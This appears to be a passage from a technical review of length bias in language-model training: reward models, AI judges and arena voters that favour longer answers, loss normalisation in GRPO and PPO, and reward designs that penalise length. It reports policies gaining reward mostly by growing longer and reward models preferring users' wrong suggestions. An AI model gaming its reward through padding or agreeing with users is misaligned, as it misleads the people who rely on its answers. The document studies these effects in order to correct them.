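Models sometimes write more than is needed when they are uncertain of the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose answers were one to three tokens long, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o exceeded the limit 29% of the time. Across all models and datasets, verbose responses contained 12 percentage points less of the correct answer's wording than concise ones did, even though a longer response has more chances to include the right words. For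 example, when asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with response length in all of them. They suggest that when no informative word stands out as likely, the model tends to start with a safe one, for instance by restating the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence. This is a correlation, and a hard question could cause both the uncertainty and the extra words. Uncertainty also can't be the whole explanation, because models add unneeded detail even when their uncertainty is surely low. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, they still follow "Jupiter" with its diameter in miles and kilometres.

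### Reward models that pay for length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the reward model was a large part of why models trained from human feedback write more than is needed. In *A Long Way to Go*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). Responses became longer on all three, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the gain in reward came from length alone.

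"A Long Way to Go" sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. If training had improved the writing, a 100-token response should score higher after training than a response of the same length did before. On the WebGPT dataset, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins. Nearly all the increase came from the model writing longer responses, which the reward model already scored higher.

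They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

R = 1 − |L / L₀ − 1|

The target length L₀ was longer than the starting model's average response. OpenAI models, used in place of human judges, chose between each trained model's responses and the starting model's.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
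|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward formula based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preference judgements. Yet length alone did not determine which responses the AI judges preferred, at least on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while responses from the model trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect the KL penalty helped, since it discourages repetitive filler and leaves the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack.

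The reward models may have learned little besides a preference for longer responses. On WebGPT, the standard reward model matched human choices 61.5% of the time. Training on data balanced so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones lowered this to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also found that longer responses tended to score higher when they scored 4,000 responses with a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They attribute this to annotators leaning towards longer responses, and to length being easier for a reward model to learn than the other qualities that make a response good.

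Developers have since curated their preference data to remove this bias, and some reward models now err in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They had a language model write three solutions to each of a set of school arithmetic problems: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

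None of the five models did. An older one built on DeBERTa performed at chance on the ordinary solutions but usually ranked the padded correct solution above the incorrect one, evidently because it was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem and more often ranked a concise incorrect solution above a padded correct one. Few readers would make that choice, even if they disliked the padding.

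The correction that Fein and colleagues propose leaves the reward model's weights alone. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. The researchers average h over the padded correct solutions, average it over the concise ones, and take the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from every response before scoring it:

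h_new = h − (p · h) p

On a separate, broader test, the correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for the DeBERTa model. For one of the newer models that penalised padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, as intended, because that model had overcorrected. Average accuracy on the test hardly changed, at 69.3% compared with 70.1%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses to the same prompt, the correction also reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on general instructions. The responses chosen there also did better under a length-adjusted comparison for four of the five models.

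Other biases were harder to remove. All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a hedge. The same kind of correction reduced this bias. The reward models also favored agreement with the user. Even on questions a model could otherwise answer, it preferred the user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. The correction did not work for this bias, and removing a single direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

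Given these results, a policy trained against the DeBERTa model would probably become wordier, while one trained against some of the newer models might learn to skip steps on arithmetic problems. However, all five reward models are public, and those used to train commercial assistants may behave differently.

### Judges and voters

Developers also compare finished models, often using language models as judges, and a bias in the judges can influence which version developers release and what they aim for next. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee that used arithmetic questions whose answers were already in the prompt. GPT-4, acting as judge, tended to choose the long answer even when it was wrong and the short one was right.

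AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, has an AI judge choose between a model's response and a baseline model's response to the same instruction. The share of choices in the model's favour is its win rate, and a developer could raise it by making responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two responses. In simplified form:

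log-odds of winning = model term + instruction term + length term

The program fits all three terms to the judge's choices, sets the length term to zero, and averages the predicted chances of winning over all instructions. Suppose the regression gives a model a 60% chance of winning on one instruction (log-odds of 0.41), and the length term adds 0.50 to the log-odds because the model's response was much longer than the baseline's. Without that term, the log-odds are −0.09 and the chance of winning drops to 48%.

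According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. Developers can still influence the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a Llama model trained to obey length limits ranged from 23% to 29%, depending only on the limit in the prompt.

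A preference for longer responses may not always be a bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a response's win rate into its desirability, such as correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", the amount of information it contains. In the paper's experiments, length affected the judges through information mass. A judge that picks the longer response may therefore be rewarding content, in which case a correction that subtracts the effect of length also subtracts some of the credit for that content. The paper instead compares responses of similar length. Neither approach can determine whether the reader wanted the extra information, and readers would differ on text like the 21% that Poddar and colleagues counted as "additional helpful information".

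Human voters respond to length and layout as well. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which ran the site, reports that the ranking changed after controlling for length and formatting. Before this adjustment, GPT-4o mini had ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational, so it can't establish whether voters prefer length itself or something that comes with it, such as a worked explanation on a reasoning question, which makes a response both longer and better.

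When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a different version of the model appeared in second place on LMArena under the name Llama 4 Maverick. Willison pointed out in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this entry was an "experimental chat version". LMArena then said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the entry for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). With the site's control for length and formatting switched on, the entry fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released model later entered the same leaderboard in 32nd place, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

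Length was at most one of the experimental entry's advantages in this case. Controlling for style moved it down three places, a small part of the gap to 32nd place. Either it differed in ways that voters liked and the control did not measure, such as tone, or it was better at the prompts people enter.

### Dividing the loss by length

A model can also become wordier when an exact check, rather than a judge, determines the reward. One reason may be that GRPO divides each response's loss terms by the number of tokens in the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division biases training towards long wrong answers.

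If two wrong answers to the same problem have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −0.87, dividing by length gives each token a penalty of 0.0087 in the short answer and 0.00087 in the long one. The update therefore discourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly. When answers are right, each token of a short one gets more reinforcement than a token of a long one. A policy trained this way should write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. Since most of its answers to hard problems are wrong, those answers should tend to get longer.

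The division also makes a length penalty's correction per word weakest for the responses that most need shortening. If a forty-word reminder scores below average because of its length, each of its words receives less than a fifth of the correction that each word in a seven-word reminder with the same advantage would receive.

Liu and colleagues propose a variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's own length, so that every token with the same advantage has the same weight. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. They also found the division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They guess that programmers carried it over from pretraining,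 where it does no harm because all training sequences have the same length.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, was tested by training a small Qwen model with each method on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

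In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) accept that wrong answers push length up but dispute this explanation. They point out that a longer response has smaller terms but more of them, so the total stays the same. For example, a thousand tokens at a thousandth each add up to one, as do a hundred tokens at a hundredth each.

One possible explanation involves the token that ends the response. When a wrong answer has a negative advantage, the policy can reduce its loss by making that token less likely, which makes it less likely to stop at that point. But the same update also lowers the probability of every other token in the answer, including those that kept it going, so the net effect on length doesn't follow from this argument.

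The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they seem. GRPO divides the penalty on every token of a wrong answer, including the ending token, by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens discourages stopping ten times as strongly as one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO removes this difference but still discourages stopping after a wrong answer, which may be one reason responses also grew under Dr. GRPO at first.

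For PPO, Fatemi and colleagues derive the effect of length more directly. PPO's second network predicts the reward at each token, and a setting called λ controls how far back the final result influences earlier tokens. When λ is below 1, the average loss is roughly proportional to

−R / (T · (1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the network's last prediction, and T is the number of tokens. With λ at its common setting of 0.95 and an R of −0.5, the loss is 0.1 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the longer wrong answer. For right answers the sign changes, and the shorter one has the lower loss. Setting λ to 1 removes the dependence on length, but then errors in the network's predictions add up over the response and make training unstable.

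In one experiment, a small reasoning model was trained with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, and responses grew longer as the loss fell. With GRPO, on four problems of the same kind, responses grew shorter. All responses in a group failed, so all advantages were zero and only the KL penalty remained. The model soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per response, probably because shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. So with GRPO, the pressure to write more comes from problems that the model solves some of the time.

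Other experiments also indicate that this pressure comes from wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained with a simpler method on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on right responses. It is less clear how much the length division matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong responses roughly balance within a GRPO update, so the bias has little effect there. The bias is more serious in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens, because it discards a much larger share of the tokens and can upset this balance.

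### When longer reasoning helps

Some of the growth in length during training is useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, responses grew under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was still rising quickly, and the model may have needed the extra length to work through the problems. The later growth under GRPO seems less useful, since Dr. GRPO avoided it without losing accuracy.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that when wrong answers create pressure to write more, a model sometimes reaches the right answer simply because it kept going, and training then reinforces the longer response. In their view, accuracy and length can therefore rise together even though better accuracy was not what first made the responses longer.

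Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers does not show how much of the text is useful. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,204 tokens on the competition problems it got right and 10,436 on those it got wrong, but, as in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, harder problems may account for much of the gap. Shortening a model's responses and testing it on the same problems is more informative. Fatemi and colleagues did this by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model a second round of PPO on eight problems that it could sometimes solve. The reward depended only on correctness and format, not length.

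| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems) | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering questions) | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The model cut between 44% and 68% of its text. Its accuracy fell by one to three points on the three mathematics tests, although the drop on AIME was only 3 answers out of 120. Its accuracy on the science questions rose by more than 12 points. Most of the text it cut had not been helping it, but a little of it probably helped on the mathematics tests.

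## How can length be put into the reward?

Fatemi and colleagues shortened their model's responses with a reward that didn't depend on length, but most developers who want brevity include length in the reward. They have three choices. The first is whether to compare a response's length with a fixed target, a fixed ceiling, or the lengths of the other responses in its group. The second is whether to apply the length term to every response or only to correct ones (gating). The third is whether to add the length term to the task reward or multiply the two.

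Let R be the task reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ℓ be the response's length in tokens, S the length term, and λ the weight on S.

| Combination | Formula | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | R + λS | 1 + λS | λS |
| Added with gating | R + λS if R = 1, otherwise R | 1 + λS | 0 |
| Multiplied | R · S | S | 0 |

When R can only be 1 or 0, gating and multiplication are equivalent, because multiplying a correct answer's reward by 0.8 is the same as subtracting 0.2 from it. They differ when a response can earn partial credit.

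WalkVLM-LR penalizes every response, right or wrong, by the squared distance between its length and a fixed ideal length. Most other published designs come from work on reasoning models, where the length usually includes both the reasoning trace and the answer, and a program can check the answer.

### Targets and ceilings set in advance

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the target. They ended each training problem with a request to think for a certain number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

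R′ = R − α · |ℓ_target − ℓ|

With α at 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3 points. A correct answer earns 1 point, so one that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores lower than a wrong answer of the requested length. The penalty is the same whether the answer is too short or too long, so a model asked for 3,000 tokens has to write about 3,000 to avoid it, even if 500 would solve the problem.

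After 700 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model L1-Exact came within about 3% of the requested length on average on mathematics problems. On tasks unlike its training data the error was 20% to 40%, mostly because it stopped early when given a large budget for a question that needed little reasoning. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than a method that cuts the trace off at the limit or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it.

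For users who care only about a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model for another 120 steps with a ceiling:

R′ = R · clip(α · (ℓ_max − ℓ) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 at the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If α stays at 0.0003, a correct answer can exceed the ceiling by 1,667 tokens before its reward reaches zero. The slope is gentle because a hard cutoff would give every overlong answer the same reward, so GRPO could not distinguish between them.

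The ceiling version (L1-Max) was as accurate as a model trained without a length term, while the exact-target version (L1-Exact) was about one point worse. With short budgets, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests using 720 tokens, and L1-Exact averaged 41.2% using 758. An exact target makes the model use tokens on easy problems that a ceiling would let it save.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, has a ceiling so high that it does not affect most responses. The length term is

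- 0 for responses of up to 16,384 tokens,
- (16,384 − ℓ) / 4,096 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens,
- −1 beyond that.

A response of 18,432 tokens, halfway along the ramp, loses 0.5 points, while one of 16,000 tokens is penalized no more than one of 500. The penalty applies whether or not the answer is right. A correct answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets −1, so the largest length penalty, 1 point, is half the gap between them, and a long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one.

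The ramp is mainly meant to stabilise training. By default, the program gave a failing reward to any response that hit the token limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Leaving those responses out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30% to 36%. Changing the clipping range then raised it to 38%, and adding the ramp raised it to 41%. The developers added the changes one after another, so the ramp's three-point gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order.

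### Comparison with the rest of the group

A single length target cannot suit both a school arithmetic problem and an olympiad problem. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, and their lengths give a rough idea of how much writing the problem takes.

The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, places each response between the shortest and longest in its group:

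S = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Suppose a model gives four correct answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens. The range is 400 tokens, so the second answer is a quarter of the way along it and gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The four length terms are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer's length term is capped at 0, so it can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. Four wrong answers of the same lengths would get 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. If all responses have the same length, every length term is zero.

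The formula depends only on relative position, so answers of 100 and 101 tokens would get 0.5 and −0.5, just like answers of 100 and 5,000 tokens.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the length term only to correct answers:

R′ = R · (1 − α · σ((ℓ − mean) / std))

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct answers to that prompt. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so an answer of average length loses α/2 and no answer can lose more than α. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

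With α at 0.1, their 7-billion-parameter model used about 2,800 tokens on the MATH benchmark instead of about 4,000, and its accuracy fell by one percentage point. With α at 0.2, it used about 9,000 tokens on AIME 2024 instead of about 14,000, and its accuracy fell by two points. Token use fell most on easy problems. Compared with the same training without a length term, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on school arithmetic and 22% on AIME.

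Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which Li and colleagues propose in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, divides by the group's average length ℓ̄:

R′ = R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

With α set to 0.33 for mathematics, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

The table below applies each formula to the four example answers. For L1, the target or ceiling is 300 tokens and α is 0.0003. Kimi's length term has a weight of 1, and Arora and Zanette's α is 0.2.

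| Design | Rewards if all four are correct | Rewards if all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L1, exact target | 0.94, 0.97, 1.00, 0.94 | −0.06, −0.03, 0, −0.06 |
| L1, ceiling | 0.56, 0.53, 0.50, 0.44 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| *DAPO* | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.50, 1.25, 1.00, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0, −0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95, 0.92, 0.89, 0.84 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| GR3 | 0.89, 0.81, 0.74, 0.63 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

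### Why wrong answers should earn nothing for brevity

The simplest additive penalty, R′ = R − λℓ, can favor guessing over reasoning on hard problems. If guessing in 10 tokens never works and reasoning for 1,000 tokens succeeds 2% of the time, guessing earns −10λ on average and reasoning earns 0.02 − 1,000λ. Guessing is therefore better unless λ is below about 0.00002, which would make the penalty on an ordinary response negligible. If the length term is a multiplier instead, guessing earns exactly zero and reasoning earns slightly more, so reasoning is better at any penalty strength. This matters because a model improves at hard problems when training reinforces its rare successes.

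On a problem the model can't solve at all, the additive penalty always favours the guess, and GRPO amplifies the effect. Four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens earn rewards of −100λ, −200λ, −300λ and −500λ, which give advantages of 1.02, 0.44, −0.15 and −1.32. The weight λ cancels out, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Under a gated or multiplied reward, all four answers earn zero, so their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training.

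Kimi's formula falls in between. In GRPO, its rewards for the four wrong answers become advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, again at any weight. This pushes the model away from its longest answer without favouring the shortest over the other two. Moonshot's own algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight has a small effect.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, applied Kimi's length reward from the first step of training, whereas Moonshot adds it only later. On logic puzzles, they tried weights from 1 down to 0.01, and responses quickly became very short. In their final comparison, the model averaged 33 tokens and solved 9% of the puzzles, while a model trained without a length term averaged 2,632 tokens and solved 79%. In three mathematics set-ups,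 responses shrank to 8 or 9 tokens and accuracy was zero or almost zero.

Even at a weight of 1, Kimi's formula gives a correct answer at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0, so short wrong answers never scored higher than long correct ones. The collapse more likely happened because the model became brief faster than it learned to solve the puzzles, and once it was writing only a few dozen tokens, there were no long correct answers left to reinforce.

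Arora and Zanette's gated reward performed better in the same experiments. The model trained with it solved 68% of the puzzles using 843 tokens. On mathematics, it scored 5 to 12 points lower than with training without a length term.

### Do correct-only rewards prevent collapse?

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such collapses by training one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with 11 reward designs under otherwise identical GRPO settings. They counted a run as collapsed when reasoning length and accuracy both fell sharply and accuracy stayed down. All eight runs that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed. Of the runs that applied it only to correct answers or used an all-or-nothing threshold, one in six collapsed. With a plain length penalty on every response, the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 88.8% to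 68.0%, and its response length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561.

They describe two sources of pressure to shorten wrong answers. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a longer wrong answer always has a slightly lower advantage than a shorter one, and the effect adds up over a thousand steps. In a group where every answer is wrong, even a trivial difference in length produces a full-sized update. With 16 responses per group and a 20% success rate, about 3% of groups are entirely wrong. Applying the length reward only to correct answers removes both pressures, because all the wrong answers in a group then earn the same reward.

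Lee and colleagues go further and argue that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, but this can't happen. With the sample standard deviation, the advantages in a group of two responses with different rewards are always 0.71 and −0.71, and none can exceed 3.75 in a group of 16. The harm comes from updates of ordinary size that carry no useful training signal.

The paper's evidence that even a minute penalty on wrong answers causes collapse is also weaker than it looks. The runs all gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and differed only in the weight of the length term for wrong ones. A run with a weight of 0.01 collapsed to 65.8% accuracy, but one of the two runs with a weight of zero also collapsed, to 59.6%. The two collapsed runs had similar lengths throughout, with 2,879 and 2,778 tokens at step 400 and 1,005 and 970 at step 800. The bonus for short correct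 answers could explain both collapses. The formula printed for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the paper describes. If the runs used that formula, pressure to shorten wrong answers cannot have caused the collapses. The plain-penalty run doesn't have this problem.

The correct-only run that collapsed shows that limiting the length reward to correct answers is not enough by itself. When every answer in a group is right, their rewards again differ only by length, and the model may keep shortening its answers until it starts making mistakes. *GDPO* also gives its length reward only to correct answers, and any such design is worth checking for this problem in all-correct groups.

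Arora and Zanette had worked out that case. If all answers are correct and their rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer's advantage is therefore

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

whatever the value of α. The 0.01-point bonus for brevity among four good reminders had the same effect. Arora and Zanette therefore left out the division by the standard deviation. When they put it back, length fell quickly and accuracy fell with it.

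*DAPO* avoids the problem differently. It discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full, so the ramp never acts on a group where length is the only difference.

### Adding against multiplying

Li and colleagues compare the two ways of combining rewards in a pair of propositions about GRPO's advantage. Let μ stand for an average over the group, σ for a standard deviation, and σ_RS for the covariance of the task reward and the length term. For an added length term, the advantage is

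A = [(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)] / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_S² + 2λσ_RS)

The length term, S − μ_S, has the same weight λ for every response, good or bad. If all task rewards in the group are equal, R − μ_R and σ_R are zero, and the formula reduces to (S − μ_S) / σ_S. The model can then raise its reward just by changing the length of its responses.

For a multiplied length term, the advantage is

A = [R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS] / √Var(RS)

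When the length term is multiplied by R, the effect of a change in length scales with R. Suppose a reward model gives one chat response R = 0.9 and another R = 0.1, and shortening either would raise S by 0.1. With an added term and λ = 1, shortening raises the reward of both by 0.1. With a multiplied term, it raises the good response's reward by 0.09 and the bad one's by only 0.01, so the model gains more reward by improving the bad response than by shortening it.

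Multiplication therefore works like a gate that opens gradually, which is useful when answers aren't simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues also tried ordinary gating for chat, applying the penalty only when the reward model's score passed a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the model earned a lower task reward than with plain GRPO, and its responses became shorter than those of the untrained model.

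If the task reward is multiplied by a length factor, it must not be negative. Under *DAPO*'s scheme, a wrong answer earns −1, and a length factor of 0.5 would raise that to −0.5, so longer wrong answers would score better. Li and colleagues avoid this in chat by subtracting a reference response's score from the reward model's score and passing the difference through a sigmoid, which makes it positive.

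Multiplication also doesn't help when all answers are correct, because R is then 1 for every answer and the advantage again reduces to (S − μ_S) / σ_S. Li and colleagues prove that some correct answers in such a group must get negative advantages, however small the penalty. An answer of average length is among them. In the example with four correct answers, the average length is 275 tokens, and an answer of that length would earn 1/1.33 = 0.752 under GR3, slightly below the group's average reward of 0.765. GR3 therefore also discards these groups.

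They choose α by running a short trial at the start of training and taking the largest value for which a top-scoring response of average length would keep a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of cases. A larger value, such as 1.0, gave much shorter responses but little improvement over the untrained model, while values below 0.33 gave longer responses with no consistent gain in accuracy.

### GR3's results

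The table shows their comparison on a small reasoning model after 800 training steps. Under truncation, an answer earns no reward if it exceeds a fixed number of tokens.

| Training | AIME 2024 score | AIME tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
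| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Truncation at 4,000 tokens lowered the score by 8.5 points on the hard competition problems but by less than one point on the easier MATH500. The difference evidently arose because most MATH500 solutions fit within the limit and fewer of the competition solutions did.

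Arora and Zanette's reward had the opposite effect, leaving AIME scores unchanged but lowering scores on the easier test. Li and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation of the lengths. If a group has two correct answers of 100 and 102 tokens, each is one standard deviation from the mean, so they get the same pair of rewards as answers of 100 and 500 tokens would. As a model becomes confident on easy problems, its answers converge in length, and small excesses are then penalized like large ones. One model trained this way, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, wrote a single line of faulty working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. GR3 divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when answers have similar lengths.

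The comparison is not quite fair to Arora and Zanette. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments with GRPO's standard advantage, which includes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards that Arora and Zanette had warned against. They also trained for 800 steps, compared with about 100 in the original work. The table suggests that the division mattered, because a twenty-fold change in α hardly changed the length on MATH500 (1,349 against 1,265 tokens), as one would expect if the division cancels out the weight. The drop to 60.5 may therefore be due more to combining the formula with GRPO than to the formula itself.

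GR3 scored higher than plain GRPO on both tests while using roughly a third fewer tokens on AIME and less than half as many on MATH500. A three-point gain on AIME is about one problem out of 30, although the researchers averaged over repeated attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model similarly scored 60.1 on AIME 2024 with GR3 and 57.1 with GRPO. On programming tasks, the same model did slightly worse with GR3 (41.6 against 42.4 on one test, 70.9 against 71.1 on another), again with far fewer tokens. The token savings are well supported, but the evidence for higher accuracy is weaker.

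Li and colleagues also trained two chat models on prompts from Chatbot Arena, using a learned reward model instead of a correctness check. Arena-Hard-Auto uses an AI judge without correcting for length, while the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
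| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of responses on Arena-Hard-Auto, while GR3 kept the larger model's response length almost unchanged and preserved all of the improvement. After GRPO, the smaller model did worse on AlpacaEval, after correction for length, than it had before the training, so much of its apparent progress on Arena-Hard-Auto may have come from wordiness. During training with GR3, responses first grew longer and then shrank, which suggests that the length factor let the model write more while that still helped.

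For chat, α was only 0.00133, so a response of twice the average length earns about 0.1% less reward than one of average length. This small penalty probably had an effect because the reward model's scores within a group were often close together, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified the remaining differences in reward.

### When to apply the penalty

According to the *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report*, responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning and performance improved with them, but long traces took a lot of compute and people often disliked them. Moonshot uses a length penalty to limit this growth, but trains without it at first because an early penalty could slow learning in preliminary experiments. The penalty is then on for the rest of the run. Moonshot also makes a separate short-reasoning model by training a finished model again with the same penalty and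 a much lower limit on response length.

Kimi k1.5 and *DAPO* both state their length penalties in full, but the penalties serve different purposes. Moonshot's penalty in Kimi k1.5 favors shorter responses whatever their length, while ByteDance's in *DAPO* rises with length and mainly keeps the longest responses from running into the limit. DeepSeek-R1's rule-based rewards had no length term.

Yuan and colleagues switch the length reward on and off according to accuracy, which avoids having to guess in advance when the model is ready. The reward applies only while accuracy on the current batch is within a set margin of the best so far, 5 percentage points in the logic experiments. It covers only correct answers, and any within 200 tokens of the shortest correct one get the full bonus. In the earlier example, the answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens would all get 0.5, and only the one of 500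 would get −0.5. Answers within the 200-token range gain nothing from being shorter, which reduces the incentive to cut useful steps. On the logic puzzles, the model solved 93% with 535 tokens, better than training without a length term. In the three mathematics set-ups, accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training, and responses were 20% to 45% shorter.

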